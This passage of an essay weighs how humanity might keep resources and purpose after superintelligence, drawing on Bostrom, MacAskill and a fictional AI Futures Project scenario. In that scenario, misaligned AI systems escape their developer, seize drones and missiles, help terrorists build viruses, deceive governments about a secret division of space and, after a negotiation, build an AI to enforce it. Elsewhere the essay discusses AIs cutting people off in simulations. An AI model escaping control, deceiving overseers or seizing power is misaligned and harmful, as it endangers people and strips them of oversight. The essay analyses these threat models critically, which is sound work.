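If people face a yearly risk of one in 10,000 of losing their share of resources, they have a 99% chance of keeping it for a century, a 37% chance of keeping it for 10,000 years, and almost no chance of keeping it for a million years. To have a 90% chance of keeping it for the Sun's remaining 5 billion years, they would need a yearly risk below one in 47 billion. An arrangement could therefore be safe enough for people with ordinary lifespans but almost certain to fail their distant descendants.

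The AI systems' own goals could provide that kind of security. A system that cared about people, and made sure its successors did too, would protect people's share without being forced to. MacAskill suggests in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that a system with some concern for humanity might take over without violence, leave people a sovereign society on Earth, and keep the resources outside the solar system. But people would have no remedy if the system later changed its mind about what caring for them required.

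Agreements among AI systems could also protect people if at least one powerful system had a goal that favored them. People could try to set up institutions in advance, such as a constitution or a treaty that gives them the solar system. Once people could no longer enforce such a treaty, it would bind AI systems only if developers had trained them to respect it or if other AI systems enforced it. In the long run, institutions would therefore protect people only through the goals and agreements of AI systems, but they could influence which goals and agreements those systems start with.

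### A scenario in which people keep the Earth

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario about such an agreement. It involves three AI systems in late 2027. Elara-3, which belongs to an American company, is loyal to people. Agent-4 has goals of its own and has escaped from a rival American company. Deep-2, a Chinese system that is also misaligned, is Agent-4's ally. (The team behind the scenario does not know when such systems will arrive, and chose 2027 to match its earlier *AI 2027*.)

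Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control of drones and missiles and help terrorists make viruses. They still think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and they expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon, so they offer a deal. Elara-3 can do what it likes with the Earth, and the three systems will divide space. Deep-2 will get 50%, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will manage the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies.

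People therefore keep the Earth and a quarter of space, which is about a billion galaxies on Armstrong and Sandberg's highest count and far more than a single star. Elara-3 would probably win a war, so its strength would justify a larger share. It accepts this one because a war would kill many people and because, like the people it represents, it would rather have a smaller share than risk losing everything.

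None of the systems trusts the others to keep the deal once one of them is strong enough to break it. They jointly design a fourth system, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal, and have factories make chips that can run nothing else. This takes nearly a year, during which governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing and put everyone under heavy surveillance. Consensus-1 later keeps the peace while people and AI systems settle space.

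The deal protects people because one of the three negotiators, Elara-3, is both loyal to them and powerful. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could still have made an agreement without Elara-3, but neither would have asked for anything on people's behalf. Many people also fare badly under the deal. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hide the division of space from China's leaders and several other governments. The authoritarian governments among them realise too late that the two systems have betrayed them, and Elara-3 helps to overthrow those governments.

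The scenario's author says a world war would have been about as plausible, and that he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the events are a little too fast and too optimistic. A reader of the project's blog also noticed that Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to prove they have terrible weapons while keeping those weapons secret, which would be difficult.

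People in the scenario settle a billion galaxies' worth of space, so another reader misread the ending in calling it a "comfortable, stagnant terrarium" in which they can never leave the Earth. The same reader's doubts about who is in charge are harder to dismiss. As Consensus-1 takes on more work, the human officials who oversee it may be unable to check its decisions and can only approve them. A commenter on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* argues that owning a resource has historically meant being able to direct its use and to deter others from taking it. By that standard, people in the scenario only partly own their quarter, because they rely on Consensus-1 to deter others from taking it.

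### Purpose when nobody needs your work

Even people with a large and secure share might find that they had nothing worthwhile to do. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers this problem in a world where people have developed superintelligence safely and use its benefits wisely. He calls the condition "post-instrumentality", because people no longer need to make an effort to get anything they want.

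Bostrom distinguishes two ways of being redundant. In *shallow redundancy*, machines do all the jobs, but people still have reasons to do things in their leisure, such as exercising to stay fit or practising the piano to play better. In *deep redundancy*, these reasons disappear too, because tiny machines could keep people fit and a change to their brains could teach them the piano overnight. He thinks people could solve the shallow problem fairly easily by learning to live well at leisure, as some have in the past.

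Bostrom offers several defences against the deeper problem. Life could be intensely pleasant and full of rich experiences, and people could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves an *artificial purpose*. According to The Independent, his example is climbing Mount Everest. Nobody needs to climb it, but someone who wants to reach the top on foot cannot get what she wants by taking a helicopter. The same article describes "sociocultural entanglement", in which a task matters because a particular person does it. For example, you might value a wooden spoon because your sister carved it for you, even if a machine could carve a better one. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* adds what Bostrom calls the "gift of purpose", which someone gives a friend by needing something that only the friend can do.

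These defences are persuasive for friendship, games and tradition. They are less persuasive for someone who wants to cure a disease, because she wants the disease gone and a machine can do that faster. She could ask the machine to leave one disease for her to cure, but then people would suffer so that she had something to do.

The writer Calum Chace doubts that the problem will arise, because every challenge people have solved has revealed new ones. That may well continue, but a superintelligence could solve the new challenges too. Arena Magazine objects that people who lived to see such a world would not keep the bodies and desires that evolution gave them. If so, they could remove their need to be useful, though some people would consider that a loss.

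Bostrom's problem, that human work would become unnecessary, arises whether or not people control the AI. If a person's AI obeyed her perfectly, her work would be just as unnecessary as if she lived on what an AI chose to give her. So people who fear idleness have a reason to fear almost any future with superintelligence.

### Whether dependence is itself a loss

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master can do as he likes all day, but only because his master permits it. On this view, disempowered people would be unfree even if the AI systems never refused them anything.

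*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* takes a more relaxed view. Its author argues that people obey the laws of physics in every detail without feeling coerced, so their decisions could also remain their own in a world arranged by a superintelligence. But a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, could have plans for people and could change those plans. The author also says that AI systems might make people harmless by cutting off their direct access to the physical world, perhaps by having them live in a simulation. People could be very happy there, but they could not leave or even check what they were told about the outside.

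Most people already have almost no influence over the world as a whole, and even someone who never votes can have a good life. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. If so, people who governed themselves on Earth might not much mind having no say over distant galaxies.

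People with a small share of resources would have good reason to miss the ability to correct mistakes. Suppose an AI system gives everyone a good life by the standards of the 2020s, and a century later people decide that those standards were wrong. They could change the rules if they had a say in them, but otherwise they could only hope that the system agreed. Having a say is valuable even to people who care only about their own welfare, because it makes their share more secure and helps them use it better.

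### Dividing the gains in advance

People have the most influence over these arrangements before AI systems become too powerful to overrule. Bostrom and colleagues propose three criteria for dividing the gains:

- *Universal benefit*: everyone alive at the transition should get a share. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk, so she should get part of the reward.
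- *Epsilon-magnanimity*: aims that hardly anyone opposes except because of their cost should get a tiny fraction of resources once that is enough to achieve them, even if they have only a little support. (Mathematicians use the Greek letter epsilon for a very small quantity.)
- *Continuity*: the transition should preserve enough order for people to keep agreements, and should avoid unnecessary upheaval in who has wealth and power.

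They illustrate the second criterion with a basic income of $40,000 a year for everyone. Paying it to 7.6 billion people would take about $300 trillion a year, which would be 5% of output if the world economy produced about $6 quadrillion. That is 50 to 75 times its size in 2017, or about six doublings. Income per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century. Six doublings would take about two centuries at that rate, but only six years if output doubled every year. In a world that rich, the difference between giving 0% and 0.1% could matter far more than the difference between 0.1% and 10%.

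Permanent disempowerment could meet the first two criteria. If AI systems gave everyone alive an equal part of one star, everyone would benefit and nobody would be poor. But it would fail the third, because AI systems would hold nearly all power. Epsilon-magnanimity works for aims that people can fully achieve with limited resources, such as good health. It does little for people who want as many happy lives as possible, since every extra galaxy could support more of them.

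Consent might not be enough to make a division fair. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a persuasive enough AI system could get almost anyone to accept almost any deal. If people talked to such a system and then agreed to keep the Earth and give up everything else, their agreement would be weak evidence that the deal was good for them.

### Who gets space

MacAskill thinks the current default for space is "seizers keepers", meaning that whoever grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. Since nearly all the Sun's energy misses the Earth, one country or company could outgrow all the others by collecting it, without attacking anyone. In his proposals for preventing this, published by Forethought, governments could ban large claims or require international approval for them. They could also agree now on rules that take effect only later, for example when the space economy reaches 1% of the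 size of the Earth's. New space laws could include a clause forbidding travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Such a clause might meet little opposition today because hardly anyone expects such travel soon.

MacAskill does not claim to know how people should eventually divide space. Equal shares sound fair, but it is unclear whether digital people and future generations should get them, or what to do about people who don't want to own a distant star. He therefore wants to keep options open. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he calls his aim *viatopia*, a state of society from which people can work out and reach a good future without committing to one utopia.

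For the same reason, he wants major new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. He cites Intelsat, the international satellite project, which began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the interim ones helped bring in countries other than the United States.

Expiry dates on laws are useful if, when the laws come up for renewal, people will be wiser and still as powerful as they are now. If AI systems gain power in the meantime, people may have to renegotiate from a much weaker position. An expiry date would be a bad idea for a law that reserved the solar system for people, but a very good idea for one that gave all of space to the first company to arrive.

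MacAskill also hopes to make AI systems content with a small share, so that people can keep the large one. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of seizing a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, it will accept nothing less than $500 trillion to stay peaceful. But if its utility is

*U = ln(1 + wealth in millions of dollars)*

about $32 billion is enough, or 0.003% of the total. The proposal is for fairly early systems, which might fail if they tried to take over. They would also have to believe that people would pay, and a system that its makers have often tested with fake offers has good reason to doubt it.

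### How long to wait

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people should be willing to wait up to 1,000 years before building superintelligence. In that time they might learn to build it without giving up nearly everything. By the approximation used earlier for delays, waiting 1,000 years puts about 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ of reachable resources out of range. If the wait raises humanity's expected share by one percentage point, the gain is more than 50,000 times the loss.

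People alive now could die during a delay of that length. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon lead to technology that stops ageing, which gives people who want very long lives a reason to want it quickly. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the population, die each year. If a good transition would let people live for many centuries, waiting one more year benefits the average person only if it raises the chance of a good transition by more than about 0.75% of its current value, for example from 75% to 75.6%. For someone with a 10% chance of dying within the year, the chance of a good transition would have to rise from 75% to over 83%.

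By this rule, a fairly long delay can be worthwhile even for people who care only about those alive today. Suppose ten years of safety research raised the chance of a good transition from 75% to 90%. About 93% of people alive today would live to see it, so the average person's chance of benefiting would rise from 75% to about 84%. The main conflict is over delays of a century or more, which almost no one alive today would survive without other advances in medicine.

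Supporters of developing AI quickly sometimes argue that humanity might destroy itself in some other way while it waits. The essay argues that almost all such dangers over 1,000 years would come from people, and that a world able to enforce a lasting pause on AI could probably control them too. This is only partly convincing. Inspectors can find a huge data centre much more easily than a small laboratory making a virus. A body strong enough to enforce a pause for 1,000 years could also become a tyranny.

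The author also suggests that people who fear dying before superintelligence arrives could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived later. Since few people choose this, the author doubts that supporters of faster AI development care so much about saving the living. But people may doubt that freezing works. One commenter feared that any revived person would be more like a twin than himself, and that the storage might fail during upheaval. The author answered that the containers need fresh liquid nitrogen only every few days or weeks, which addresses the worry about storage but not the one about identity.

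MacAskill proposes much shorter delays. He wants to slow the intelligence explosion so that governments have time to react. He thinks the United States and China might both agree to this, since leaders who already have power have little reason to gamble on a new world order. If one side cheated, the other would probably find out and could speed up again. Such a delay might last only a few years, and most people alive today would live to see the end of it.
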